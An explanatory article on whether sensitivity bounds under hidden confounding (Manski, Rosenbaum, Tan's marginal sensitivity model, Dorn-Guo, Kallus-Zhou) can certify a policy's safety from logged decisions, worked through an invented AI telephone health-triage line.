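# Can a marginal sensitivity bound certify an AI system's safety from logged decisions with hidden confounding?

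## Why a log of decisions can mislead about a new policy

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how a new rule would perform. People in statistics and reinforcement learning use it when trying the new rule directly would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Taufiq (2024) points out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that a doctor assessing a new treatment would ideally run a randomised trial, but the trial may cost too much or be unethical, while records of past patients already exist.

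Developers and regulators of AI systems often want to know how much harm a system would do under a new policy, but only have a log of what happened under an old one. Estimates from such a log can be badly wrong if the old decisions depended on something unrecorded that also affected the outcomes. Under the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, analysts assume a limit on that dependence and calculate the worst outcome the limit allows. Whether this worst case can serve as a safety certificate for an AI system is disputed.

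### A health line and its log

The telephone health line described below and all its numbers are invented, but the idea is plausible. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations, after a pilot that cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*).

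On the invented line, an AI system talks to each caller and then either gives self-care advice or refers the caller to a doctor. A nurse listens in and can override the choice. For each call, the software stores the context X (the caller's age and reported symptoms), the action A that the caller finally received, and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the caller entered hospital within a week and 0 otherwise. The logging policy is the rule that chose the logged actions, which here is partly the software and partly the nurse. The target policy is the rule whose results we want to predict.

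Suppose the log holds 10,000 calls from one class of callers, all with the same recorded context. In 8,000 of these calls the caller got self-care advice, and 8 of those callers were admitted to hospital within a week. The other 2,000 callers got a referral. The operator now proposes to give self-care advice to everyone in the class. The regulator has set a ceiling of 2 admissions per 1,000 callers.

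The regulator needs the admission rate that would have followed if all 10,000 callers had received self-care advice. Statisticians write Y(a) for the potential outcome of a case under action a, which is the outcome the case would have if that action were taken. Every caller has two potential outcomes, Y(self-care) and Y(referral), and the log shows only the one for the action taken. Y(self-care) is therefore permanently missing for the 2,000 referred callers. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for choices inside AI systems, such as which language model should answer a query. If the harder queries in a log went to the larger model, the log can make that model look worse than it is.

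### Weighting the log

The standard remedy is inverse propensity weighting, in which the callers who did get self-care advice stand in for those who did not. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the estimator, which in the notation used here is:

V̂ = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / e(Xᵢ) ] × Yᵢ

N is the number of logged cases. π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) is the probability that the target policy would take the logged action in that context. The denominator e(Xᵢ) is the nominal propensity, the probability of the logged action given the recorded context alone. A logged case counts as more than one case if the target policy is more likely than the logging policy to take its action, and it gets zero weight if the target policy would never take that action.

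On the health line the target policy always gives self-care advice, so π is 1 for the self-care calls and 0 for the referrals. Self-care advice went to 8,000 of the 10,000 callers, so e(X) is 0.8 and each self-care call has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. It represents itself and a quarter of a referred caller. The 8 admissions become 10, and 10 in 10,000 is 1 per 1,000, half the ceiling. (With a single class of callers this is simply the rate among those who got self-care advice, 8 in 8,000. The weights start to do real work when a log mixes many classes with different propensities.)

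A regulator who stopped here would approve the policy. But the estimate is only as good as two conditions behind it.

One is overlap, which requires that every action the target policy may take had some chance of appearing in the log. If the line had referred every caller in this class, there would be no self-care calls to weight. The estimate would also be unreliable if only 1 caller in 100 had received self-care advice, because each of those callers would stand for 100 people and one admission more or less would change the result substantially. In a simulated recommender system with 10,000 possible items, Douglas and colleagues found that 1,000 observations from a logging policy concentrated on the promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from one that chose uniformly at random. An analyst can check overlap in the recorded context by counting, and at 80% self-care advice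 the health line passes easily.

Counting does not help with the other condition, the absence of hidden confounding. Under this condition, as Taufiq words it, the logged action depends only on the context and perhaps on independent randomness. In a hospital, the data would have to include everything clinicians used to choose a treatment. A hidden confounder, written U, is an unrecorded factor that influences both the logged action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives a driving example in which unrecorded road or weather conditions may affect both the decision to brake and the chance of an accident.

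When a designer assigns actions at random with known probabilities, there is no hidden confounding, as Douglas and colleagues note of their own setting. Outside such cases, the assumption of no hidden confounding is hard to believe. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider it "almost always violated" when the logging policy is unknown, and add that people often leave it unstated. Clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and little of that reaches the electronic record. Even automated systems at technology firms act on features that their logs omit. One of the paper's examples is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient may arrive at the emergency department with undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the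 antibiotics, while also making the case more dangerous. Anyone who compared early with late antibiotics in the records would blame the delay for some of the harm caused by the heart failure.

Recording more information makes hidden confounding less likely, but it also makes the action easier to predict, which pushes some propensities towards 0 or 1 and reduces overlap. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits this observation to D'Amour and colleagues. If the health line recorded breathlessness, and the nurse had referred every breathless caller, the log would contain no breathless caller who got self-care advice.

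### What the nurse heard

On the health line the obvious candidate for U is the caller's voice. The nurse hears that someone is struggling for breath, or confused, and overrides the software. The log keeps only the listed symptoms. Suppose the calls really divided like this:

| How the caller sounded | Calls | Got self-care advice | Of these, entered hospital | Admissions per 1,000 after self-care advice |
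|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 8,000 | 7,500 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Unwell | 2,000 | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| All callers | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 1 |

Only the bottom row is visible in the log. Under the target policy, all 2,000 callers who sounded unwell would get self-care advice. At 10 per 1,000, about 20 of them would enter hospital, along with about 3 of the other callers, for an overall rate of 2.3 per 1,000. That rate is above the ceiling, although weighting estimated it at half the ceiling.

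The weighting formula would have given the right answer with the true propensity, the probability of the logged action given both X and U. For callers who sounded unwell, this probability is 500/2,000, or 0.25, so each of their 5 admissions should have counted four times instead of 1.25. But nobody can calculate true propensities from a log that doesn't record U.

Exactly the same log could have come from a line where the nurse's overrides had nothing to do with how ill the callers were, and then 1 per 1,000 would be correct. A longer log would not separate the two stories. With ten million calls the analyst would know the admission rate among self-care callers very precisely and would know no more than before about the referred ones. Economists distinguish statistical imprecision, which shrinks as data accumulate, from identification problems, which do not, and Manski (2026), in *Coping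 with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that identification is often the dominant difficulty. (Eight admissions are also few enough for chance to matter, but that is a separate worry.)

### Bounds that assume nothing about confounding

How wrong could the estimate be? Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, worked out what the data can establish when the analyst assumes nothing at all about why cases received the actions they did. The argument starts by splitting the mean potential outcome into the cases that received action a and those that did not:

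E[Y(a)] = E[Y(a) | A = a] × P(A = a) + E[Y(a) | A ≠ a] × P(A ≠ a)

The log supplies every term except E[Y(a) | A ≠ a], the mean outcome under action a for cases that received a different action. Since Y is either 0 or 1, this mean lies between 0 and 1. Substituting 0 and 1 gives the lower and upper bounds, respectively.

For the health line, the known part is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. If none of the 2,000 referred callers would have entered hospital after self-care advice, the rate is 0.8 per 1,000. If all of them would have, it is 0.0008 + 0.2 = 0.2008, or 200.8 per 1,000. These bounds are sharp, meaning the data can't narrow them without an added assumption.

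A range from 0.8 to 200.8 per 1,000 does not help a regulator with a ceiling of 2. The width of the range always equals the share of cases that did not receive the action, here 20%, so the method is close to useless for rare harms. At the same admission rate, the upper bound would drop below 2 only if the log contained no more than about 10 referrals in 10,000 calls, which would mean the line was already running something very close to the policy being tested.

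When outcomes are 0 or 1, worst-case bounds also can't show that one action is better than another, because the range for the difference between the two actions' mean outcomes is always exactly 1 wide and always includes zero. Namkoong and colleagues therefore call the bounds too conservative for comparing actions. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in the 1950s and later gave them up as too wide to be useful, as both Manski and Ding recount.

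Manski defends wide bounds by appealing to what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, the principle that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. An analyst who assumes there is no hidden confounding gets a single number that few people familiar with nurses would believe, while making no assumptions gives a credible range that is too wide to use. An intermediate assumption can narrow the range. For instance, if callers reach the nurses more or less at random, so that each nurse's callers are equally ill on average, then the bounds from each nurse's calls must all hold at once and the answer lies where they overlap. In Manski's illustration, the bounds on a survival probability from three clinicians' records are 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1, so the probability must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. On the health line, however, this approach would give a useful upper bound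 only if at least one nurse hardly ever referred anyone.

The other way to narrow the range is to limit the confounding. The ceiling allows 20 admissions among 10,000 callers, and the log already shows 8, so the policy reaches the ceiling if 12 of the 2,000 referred callers would have entered hospital after self-care advice. That is 6 per 1,000, six times the rate among the callers who actually got the advice. Someone who knows the nurses and their callers might find a sixfold difference absurd or quite likely, but people can at least debate it. The upper bound of 200.8 per 1,000, by contrast, assumes that every referred caller would have entered hospital after self-care advice.

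Sensitivity analysis makes this kind of judgement explicit. In the procedure that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the analyst states how strongly unobserved factors may act and gets a range of values for the policy. The estimate is trustworthy despite the confounding if the range is narrow, but the analyst should collect data that resolve the confounding if it is wide. In Tan's version, the stated limit is a single number, Λ (Lambda), and a value of 1 means no hidden confounding. A certificate would then be a statement that the worst-case harm rate for a stated Λ, including sampling error, stays below a ceiling fixed in advance.

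There are four views on whether regulators should trust such a certificate. The most favourable is that regulators should approve policies on their worst-case bound, because stating a limit on confounding is better than silently assuming no confounding. More cautious people accept the calculation but insist that someone first measure the confounding limit, since an operator could otherwise pick a Λ that its own policy passes. Critics of the model's form object to assuming one limit for every case, because the nurse may have learned nothing from one caller's voice and a great deal from another's. Others would rather spend the effort on experiments and complete records, so that much less depends on a guess about what the log left out.

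## How the marginal sensitivity model turns an assumption into a bound

Statisticians first quantified a hidden confounder during the argument over smoking and lung cancer. By the late 1950s the association was very strong. *SISCER Module 12 Lecture 3* (Ye and Zhao, 2023) reproduces 1956 figures in which the lung cancer death rate was 0.07 per 1,000 for men who did not smoke and 1.66 per 1,000 for men who smoked more than 25 grams a day. Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, suggested that a genotype might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and nobody could rule this out because they had no way to measure such a genotype.

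In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues based their argument on how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the link between smoking and the disease. Suppose smokers get lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, but smoking is harmless and the whole difference comes from a "hormone X" that smokers produce more often. Then hormone producers must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

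Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, gives a short proof. Let s and n be the shares of smokers and non-smokers who produce the hormone, and let r₁ and r₀ be the cancer risks with and without it, with r₁ the larger. The ratio of the two groups' risks is:

[ s r₁ + (1 − s) r₀ ] / [ n r₁ + (1 − n) r₀ ]

Adding the numerators of two fractions and adding their denominators gives a fraction that lies between the two. Here the two fractions are s/n and (1 − s)/(1 − n). The second is below 1 when smokers produce the hormone more often, so the ratio of risks can't exceed s/n, and a ninefold ratio requires s/n to be at least nine. The hormone would also have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, although Cornfield's group proved only the requirement on prevalence. VanderWeele and Ding later showed that, for a ninefold association, at least one of these two factors must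 be about 17.5 or more.

After this, a critic who said that something hidden might explain the association also had to believe that the hidden factor was strong enough, and a ninefold difference in genotype seemed unlikely. Weaker associations have held up less well. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Probability Weighting Estimators via the Percentile Bootstrap*, recall a 1990 review which concluded that observational data strongly supported a protective effect of dietary carotenoids against lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. The earlier association may have arisen because people who take vitamins tend to be healthier and richer to begin with.

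Cornfield's inequality works only for yes-or-no outcomes and doesn't account for chance. It also can show only whether confounding could explain an entire association, while the regulator of the health line wants to know how high the admission rate could be.

### Rosenbaum's biased coin

In 1987 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed a model that limits how much a hidden confounder may affect who gets which action. It compares two cases with the same recorded context and assumes that their odds of getting the action differ by at most a factor Γ (Gamma). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Writing e(x, u) for the true propensity, the assumption is that for any two values u and u′ of the hidden confounder:

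1/Γ ≤ [ e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u)) ] ÷ [ e(x, u′) / (1 − e(x, u′)) ] ≤ Γ

Rosenbaum designed the model for matched pairs. On the health line, an analyst would pair a caller who got self-care advice with a caller of the same age and symptoms who got a referral. Without hidden confounding, a fair coin might as well have decided which of the two got the advice. With Γ = 2 the coin may be biased, and the chance that it favoured a particular caller could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. (The general limits are 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).)

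The analyst then assumes that every coin had whichever bias would best explain away the finding, and recalculates the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance if the action had no effect. This worst-case p-value rises with Γ until the finding is no longer statistically significant. The Γ at which this happens is a breakdown value, which Ye and Zhao call the "sensitivity value" and put at 9 for Cornfield's example.

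Matched pairs are awkward for off-policy evaluation. One-to-one matching on the health line would use only 2,000 of the 8,000 self-care calls. Zhao and colleagues note that confidence intervals under Rosenbaum's model usually require the action to affect everyone equally, and self-care advice surely affects some callers more than others. Analysts who already weight their logs by propensities need a limit on how wrong those propensities can be.

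### Tan's inequality

In 2006 Tan, in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*, supplied one. Instead of comparing two cases with each other, Tan's marginal sensitivity model compares the true propensity with the nominal one:

1/Λ ≤ [ e(X, U) / (1 − e(X, U)) ] ÷ [ e(X) / (1 − e(X)) ] ≤ Λ

The nominal odds of self-care advice on the health line are 4. If Λ = 2, the true odds for any caller lie between 2 and 8, and the true propensity lies between about 0.67 and 0.89. The weight of each self-care call could then be anything from 1.125 to 1.5, instead of exactly 1.25.

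The invented nurse needs a much larger Λ. Callers who sounded unwell got self-care advice with probability 0.25, so their odds were 1/3, a twelfth of the nominal odds. Callers who sounded well had odds of 15, which is 3.75 times the nominal odds. The smallest Λ that covers both groups is 12. (If the nurse had referred every caller who sounded unwell, their odds would be 0 and no finite Λ would do, a difficulty that also arises when software decides deterministically.)

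Λ and Γ are on different scales, although people sometimes quote them side by side. Zhao (2019), in *Bootstrapping Sensitivity Analysis*, sets out how they relate:

- If Rosenbaum's model holds with Γ no larger than Λ, then Tan's model holds with that Λ. The nominal propensity is an average of true propensities over the values of U, so the nominal odds lie between the lowest and highest true odds. If no two true odds differ by more than a factor Λ, none of them can differ by more than that from a value in between.
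- If Tan's model holds with Λ, then Rosenbaum's holds with a Γ of at most Λ². One caller's odds could be Λ times the nominal odds while another's are 1/Λ times the nominal odds, and those two callers differ by Λ².

On the health line, Γ would be 15 divided by 1/3, or 45, which is within the required range of 12 to 144. The same limit of 2 therefore permits more confounding in Tan's model than in the other.

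The inequality so far is about actions, and the regulator cares about outcomes. Tan gets from one to the other with Bayes' rule. Take U to be the potential outcome Y(a) itself, and write e(X, y) for the probability that a case with context X and potential outcome y received action a. Among the cases that received a different action, the density of the outcome y is:

f(y | A ≠ a, X) = [ 1 − e(X, y) ] × f(y | X) / [ 1 − e(X) ]

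Among the cases that did receive action a, it is:

f(y | A = a, X) = e(X, y) × f(y | X) / e(X)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes f(y | X), which nobody can observe, and leaves:

f(y | A ≠ a, X) / f(y | A = a, X) = [ e(X) / (1 − e(X)) ] ÷ [ e(X, y) / (1 − e(X, y)) ]

The right-hand side is the nominal odds divided by the true odds, so it lies between 1/Λ and Λ. (For a yes-or-no outcome, the densities are probabilities.) Tan's limit on the odds therefore implies that no outcome of the action is more than Λ times, or less than 1/Λ times, as common among the cases that did not get the action as among those that did. The log supplies the outcomes of the cases that got the action. The outcomes the action would have produced in the other cases are the missing term that Manski could only place between 0 and 1.

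### Two versions of the hidden confounder

The derivation above took U to be the potential outcome, as Tan did in 2006. Zhao and colleagues do the same, following a suggestion by the epidemiologist James Robins. Whatever the nurse heard can bias the estimate only through its connection with the outcome, so it is enough to limit how strongly the decision depends on the outcome. This is why the model can treat a caller's future as a cause of the nurse's decision, odd as that may look.

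Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, let U be any collection of unrecorded factors that would remove the hidden confounding if recorded. This version is closer to how people talk about confounders, since one can ask a nurse about voices but not about potential outcomes. Zhang, Xu and Tan (2025), in *Distributionally Enhanced Marginal Sensitivity Model and Bounds*, state that both versions give the same sharp bounds for a given Λ.

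The choice of U does change the Λ that a particular log requires. The health line needs a Λ of 12 when U is the caller's voice, but 7.6 when U is the potential outcome. Of the 2,000 referred callers, 1,500 sounded unwell and 500 sounded well. At the admission rates in the earlier table, about 15.2 of them would have entered hospital after self-care advice. That is a rate of 7.6 per 1,000, compared with 1 per 1,000 among callers who got the advice. The voice separates the advised callers from the referred ones more sharply than the outcomes do, because most callers who sound unwell would have been fine at home. People who disagree about whether Λ is 5 or 10 should therefore first agree on what U is.

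The same gap explains a complaint about the version with unrecorded factors, which is that it limits the link between U and the action but not the link between U and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues add a limit on how far U can shift the distribution of outcomes. If both limits are 2, the worst case moves only half as far from the unconfounded estimate as it does under Tan's limit alone. However, anyone who uses the second limit has to defend it as a further assumption.

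### Computing the worst case

The analyst has to find the most damaging hidden confounding that Λ allows. Tan treats this as a linear programme, a search for the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum whose unknowns must satisfy linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the density ratios, one for each logged case that got the action.

Tan illustrates the programme with an imaginary population of older men, in which 80,000 of those with a high income drink alcohol and 52,000 of these drinkers (65%) have headaches. To estimate how common headaches would be among the high-income non-drinkers if they drank, the analyst uses the 80,000 drinkers as stand-ins. With Λ = 1.5, each drinker can count for anywhere from 1/1.5 to 1.5. To make headaches as rare as possible, the analyst counts each of the 28,000 drinkers without headaches as 1.5, which makes 42,000. The total has to stay at 80,000, so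 the drinkers with headaches make up the remaining 38,000, or 47.5%.

Tan repeats this for the other groups. After adjusting for income, 70.0% of men would have headaches if they all drank and 58.3% if none did. At Λ = 1.5, the first figure could be as low as 64.5% and the second as high as 66.9%, so hidden confounding of this size could account for the entire difference.

The total must stay at 80,000 because reweighting the logged cases must not change how common each recorded context is, which is already known from the log. With two income groups, this gives two constraints. Continuous measurements such as age and blood pressure give infinitely many, of which Tan keeps a finite selection. Dropping constraints can only enlarge the set of permitted weights, so the resulting range is valid but possibly too wide.

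Tan also applied the method to real data on right heart catheterization, in which doctors pass a catheter into the heart to monitor critically ill patients. Of the 5,735 patients in the data, 2,184 had the procedure. After adjustment for 75 measured characteristics, 30-day survival was 64.0% with the procedure and 69.2% without it, which suggests that the procedure does harm. At Λ = 1.2, the range for survival with the procedure was 60.8% to 66.9%, still below the range without it, 67.2% to 70.9%. At Λ = 1.5 the two ranges overlapped, so moderate confounding would be enough to explain the apparent harm, even after adjustment for the 75 characteristics. Such confounding could arise if doctors chose the procedure more often for patients who were sicker in ways that were not recorded.

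Tan's ranges left out sampling error. Zhao and colleagues supplied it, together with a faster calculation. They start from the weighting estimator and let each weight vary within the limits that Λ allows. For a logged case that got the action, the weight 1/e(X, U) becomes

1 + z × (1 − e(X)) / e(X), with z anywhere between 1/Λ and Λ

The estimator then divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights, instead of by the number of cases, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes. This estimate is a ratio of two linear functions of the unknown z values, so maximising it is a linear fractional programme. At the maximum, every case with an outcome above some threshold gets z = Λ and every other case gets z = 1/Λ. A computer can find the maximum by sorting the outcomes and trying each possible threshold, which is easy even for a very large log.

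The bootstrap accounts for sampling error. The analyst creates, say, 1,000 new logs by sampling cases from the original with replacement, then re-estimates the propensities in each and computes the lowest and highest possible estimates. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile of the 1,000 lowest values to the 95th percentile of the 1,000 highest. In simulations with 200 cases, these intervals missed the true value about as often as they should when overlap was good, but in up to a third of the runs when some propensities were close to 0.

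Zhao and colleagues tried the method on a survey of American adults, comparing 234 people who had eaten more than 12 servings of fish in the previous month with 873 who had eaten one or none. The fish eaters had more mercury in their blood, and the 90% interval for the difference stayed above zero at Λ = 2.72 but not at Λ = 7.39. Under Rosenbaum's model, with matched pairs, the interval stayed above zero even at Γ = 7.39. The results differ partly because Λ and Γ are on different scales.

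Dorn and Guo proved that the range of Zhao and colleagues is too wide, however large the log. Zhao and colleagues' method lets every weight move independently, so it permits propensities that contradict the log. Suppose half the cases in a log got the action at every value of the recorded context x. A true propensity of 1/3 for negative x and 2/3 for positive x would satisfy Tan's inequality at Λ = 2, but it would mean that two thirds of the cases with positive x got the action, when only half did in the log.

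Their main illustration uses the same kind of log. The context x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², a fair coin decides the action, and the outcome is normal with mean x and variance 1. The unconfounded estimate of the mean outcome is 0. At Λ = 2, the sharp range runs from −0.27 to +0.27, while the range of Zhao and colleagues extends at least to ±0.27 × √(σ² + 1). If σ is 3, that is about ±0.85, more than three times as wide as the sharp range, and the excess grows without limit as σ increases. The sharp range doesn't depend on σ, because a hidden confounder can't alter differences between recorded contexts.

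The repair looks at each context separately. The worst case raises the density of the highest outcomes by a factor Λ and lowers the density of the others by the same factor. Let s be the share of cases at the top. The reweighted outcomes still have to add up to a whole distribution, so:

s × Λ + (1 − s) × 1/Λ = 1, which gives s = 1/(Λ + 1)

At Λ = 2, the top third of outcomes count double and the other two thirds count half. The cutoff is the conditional quantile at level Λ/(Λ + 1), meaning that this fraction of cases with the same context have outcomes below it. In the normal example, this weighting raises the mean of the cases that did not get the action by about 0.55. Those are half of all cases, so the overall mean rises by about 0.27.

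Dorn and Guo showed that the analyst can replace the infinitely many constraints with a single one. The analyst only has to estimate that one quantile for each context and require the weights to balance it, so that its weighted average over the cases that got the action equals its average over all cases. Adding other constraints of the same kind then doesn't change the bound. If the analyst estimates the quantile badly, the range in a large log comes out too wide, not too narrow, so the error makes a safety claim more cautious.

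In small samples, the narrower ranges leave less room for sampling error. In one simulation with 500 cases, 90% intervals based on a correct linear model of the quantile contained the whole sharp range about 85% of the time, while the intervals of Zhao and colleagues always did. Dorn and Guo's statistical guarantees assume a continuous outcome, although their sharp bounds also hold for discrete outcomes, including yes-or-no harms.

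They also derive a formula for normally distributed outcomes, in which the effect of a given Λ is proportional to how much outcomes vary among cases with the same recorded context. If the context and the action predicted the outcome perfectly, no amount of hidden confounding would matter. Recording better predictors of harm therefore narrows the bound even if Λ stays the same.

### The bound for a yes-or-no harm

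When Y is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, no optimisation software is necessary. Let p be the logged harm rate among cases that got the action, e their nominal propensity, and q the unknown harm rate that the remaining cases would have had under the same action. Tan's limit on the density ratio applies to each of the two possible outcomes:

- Harm can be at most Λ times as common among the remaining cases, so q ≤ Λp.
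- The absence of harm must be at least 1/Λ times as common, so 1 − q ≥ (1 − p)/Λ, or q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)/Λ.

The limit Λp is the stricter of the two whenever p is at most 1/(Λ + 1). At Λ = 2 this covers any harm rate up to a third, and a safety regulator will rarely deal with anything higher. The worst case for the whole population is then the logged rate for the share e plus Λ times that rate for the share 1 − e:

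worst-case harm rate = e × p + (1 − e) × Λp = p [ e + (1 − e)Λ ]

If the log covers several classes of callers, the analyst applies the formula within each class and averages the results, weighting each class by its share of all calls.

On the health line p is 0.001 and e is 0.8. At Λ = 2 the worst case is 0.001 × (0.8 + 0.4), or 1.2 per 1,000, comfortably below the ceiling of 2. Manski's upper bound of 200.8 per 1,000 comes back only if Λ is unlimited. (Beyond Λ = 999 the other limit on q takes over, and the worst case approaches 200.8 as Λ grows.)

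The method of Zhao and colleagues gives a looser bound even with only one class of callers. It assigns a weight of 1.5 to each of the 8 admissions and 1.125 to each of the other 7,992 self-care calls. These weights add up to 9,003, although they are supposed to represent 10,000 callers. The admissions account for 12 of that total, so the bound is 12 divided by 9,003, or 1.33 per 1,000.

Instead of choosing Λ and computing the worst case, one can start from the ceiling c and solve for the Λ at which the worst case reaches it. This is the breakdown value:

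breakdown value = (c/p − e) / (1 − e)

For the health line, the breakdown value is (2 − 0.8)/0.2 = 6, which matches the sixfold difference between referred and advised callers found earlier by counting admissions. The looser calculation of Zhao and colleagues would put it at about 4.5, so a regulator who required the conclusion to hold up to Λ = 5 would reject a policy that the data and the assumption together support. Dorn and Guo warn that a conclusion may look fragile only because the bound isn't sharp.

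The breakdown value also depends heavily on how often the logging policy took the action. Suppose the line had been more cautious and had given self-care advice on only 20% of calls, with the same harm rate of 1 per 1,000 among them. The unconfounded estimate would be unchanged, but the outcome under self-care would now be missing for 80% of callers.

| Λ | Worst case per 1,000 if 80% of calls got self-care advice | Worst case per 1,000 if 20% did |
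|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The breakdown value falls from 6 to 2.25. The further the new policy departs from the old one, the less confounding it takes to reach the ceiling, so a log from the old policy is less able to certify a very different one. These figures do not account for sampling error.

Tan describes two ways to use such results. An analyst can report the breakdown value and let readers judge it, or can fix the largest plausible Λ in advance and consider only the worst case up to that limit. A certificate requires the second approach, and Tan warns that judging which values are plausible can be "enormously difficult", partly because the meaning of Λ depends on what context the log records.

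The example of the nurse who listened to voices shows why that judgement matters. With U as the potential outcome, the true Λ was 7.6, and the formula gives 0.001 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 7.6), or 2.32 per 1,000, which is exactly the rate the new policy would have produced. With U as the voice and Λ = 12, the worst case is 3.2 per 1,000, a valid but loose bound. A regulator who had settled on Λ = 5 would have correctly calculated a worst case of 1.8 per 1,000 and certified a policy that breaks the ceiling.

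## The case for approving policies on their worst-case bound

Supporters of the worst-case bound point out that the ordinary weighted estimate also assumes a value for Λ, which is 1, meaning no hidden confounding. Λ = 2 is a weaker assumption because it covers that case and many others. Anyone who would approve a policy on the ordinary estimate therefore has little reason to object when a regulator also asks for the worst case at Λ = 2.

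The ordinary estimate can be badly misleading, as it was for hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies suggested that hormones protected women from coronary heart disease after menopause, and doctors increasingly prescribed them for prevention. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. Heart disease was 40–50% less common among hormone users in the observational study, but so much more common among them in the trial that the researchers stopped the hormone arm early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%. One explanation is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better, which the data did not capture.

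Kallus and Zhou (2018) use this case in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* to motivate a method for choosing policies under Tan's model. They published an extended version in 2021, and most later work in this area builds on or competes with it.

### Worst-case regret against a baseline

The method compares each candidate policy with a baseline policy, usually the current standard of care. If V is the average loss under a policy, so that lower is better, then the regret of a candidate π against the baseline π₀ is:

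R(π) = V(π) − V(π₀)

A negative regret is an improvement. Hidden confounding makes the true regret unknowable from the log, so the analyst computes the largest regret that any confounding within Λ could produce and searches for the policy that minimizes it. This approach is called minimax regret.

The current policy is the baseline, so its regret is 0. If it is one of the candidates, the search can never end with a worst-case regret above 0, because the analyst can always keep it. A result clearly below 0 means that the new policy beats the current one under any confounding that Λ allows.

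Suppose 6 of the health line's 2,000 referred callers entered hospital within a week. Current practice then led to 14 admissions among 10,000 callers, or 1.4 per 1,000, which we observe directly and don't have to estimate. Giving everyone self-care advice would lead to at most 8 + 2Λ admissions. At Λ = 2 this bound is 12, two fewer than now, so the proposal passes. At Λ = 3 the bound equals the current 14, and above 3 the proposal fails.

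A real log covers many classes of callers, and a policy can treat each class differently. An operator could try thousands of such rules on one log and submit the one with the best score, which may have scored well by luck. Kallus and Zhou therefore prove a guarantee that holds for every policy in a class at once, including whichever one the operator picks. In simplified form, with high probability:

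true regret ≤ worst-case regret in the log + C / (ν√n)

Here n is the number of logged cases and ν is the smallest true propensity of any action. C grows with the range of the outcomes, the flexibility of the policy class and the confidence required. The last term shrinks as the log grows. They also prove that, with enough data, the chosen policy's worst-case regret gets arbitrarily close to the lowest that any policy in the class could achieve. Both results require outcomes within a known range, some overlap and, crucially, a Λ large enough to cover the actual confounding.

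The constants in this guarantee are too large for it to be useful when harms are rare. At 95% confidence, the last term for 10,000 health-line calls is at least 0.52, or 520 admissions per 1,000, and the line would need about 2.7 billion calls to reduce it to 1 per 1,000. The theorem shows that the approach is sound given enough calls. With a log of realistic size, a regulator would do better to let the operator choose a policy using half of the calls and then compute a bootstrap interval for that single policy on the other half.

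### The hormone data

Kallus and Zhou first tested the method on 50 simulated logs of 200 cases each, with a true Λ of 1.5. Standard methods that assume no hidden confounding chose worse policies than theirs did.

The test on the Women's Health Initiative is more informative, because a trial was available to check the answers. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The loss was systolic blood pressure, minus a bonus for each treated woman that stood for the known benefits of hormones, such as relief from menopausal symptoms. The bonus was artificial, and they varied it to see how the method behaves when treatment is mostly bad, mixed or mostly good. The baseline was to treat nobody. These are some of the regrets on the trial data, where negative numbers are improvements:

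| Λ used to choose the policy | Bonus 0.57 | Bonus 0.93 | Bonus 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.59 | +0.24 | −0.37 |
| 1.20 | 0.00 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| 1.35 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| 7.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the small bonus, assuming almost no hidden confounding led to a harmful policy, while a slightly larger Λ prevented the harm because the resulting policy treated nobody. With the middle bonus, the robust policy produced a real gain instead of harm by treating some women, who were younger on average. With the large bonus, the robust policy only lost benefits that a naive analyst would have captured.

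The middle column is the supporters' best evidence, but the gain appears only for Λ between about 1.15 and 1.25. At 1.35 the policy did slightly worse than treating nobody, though the difference may be sampling error.

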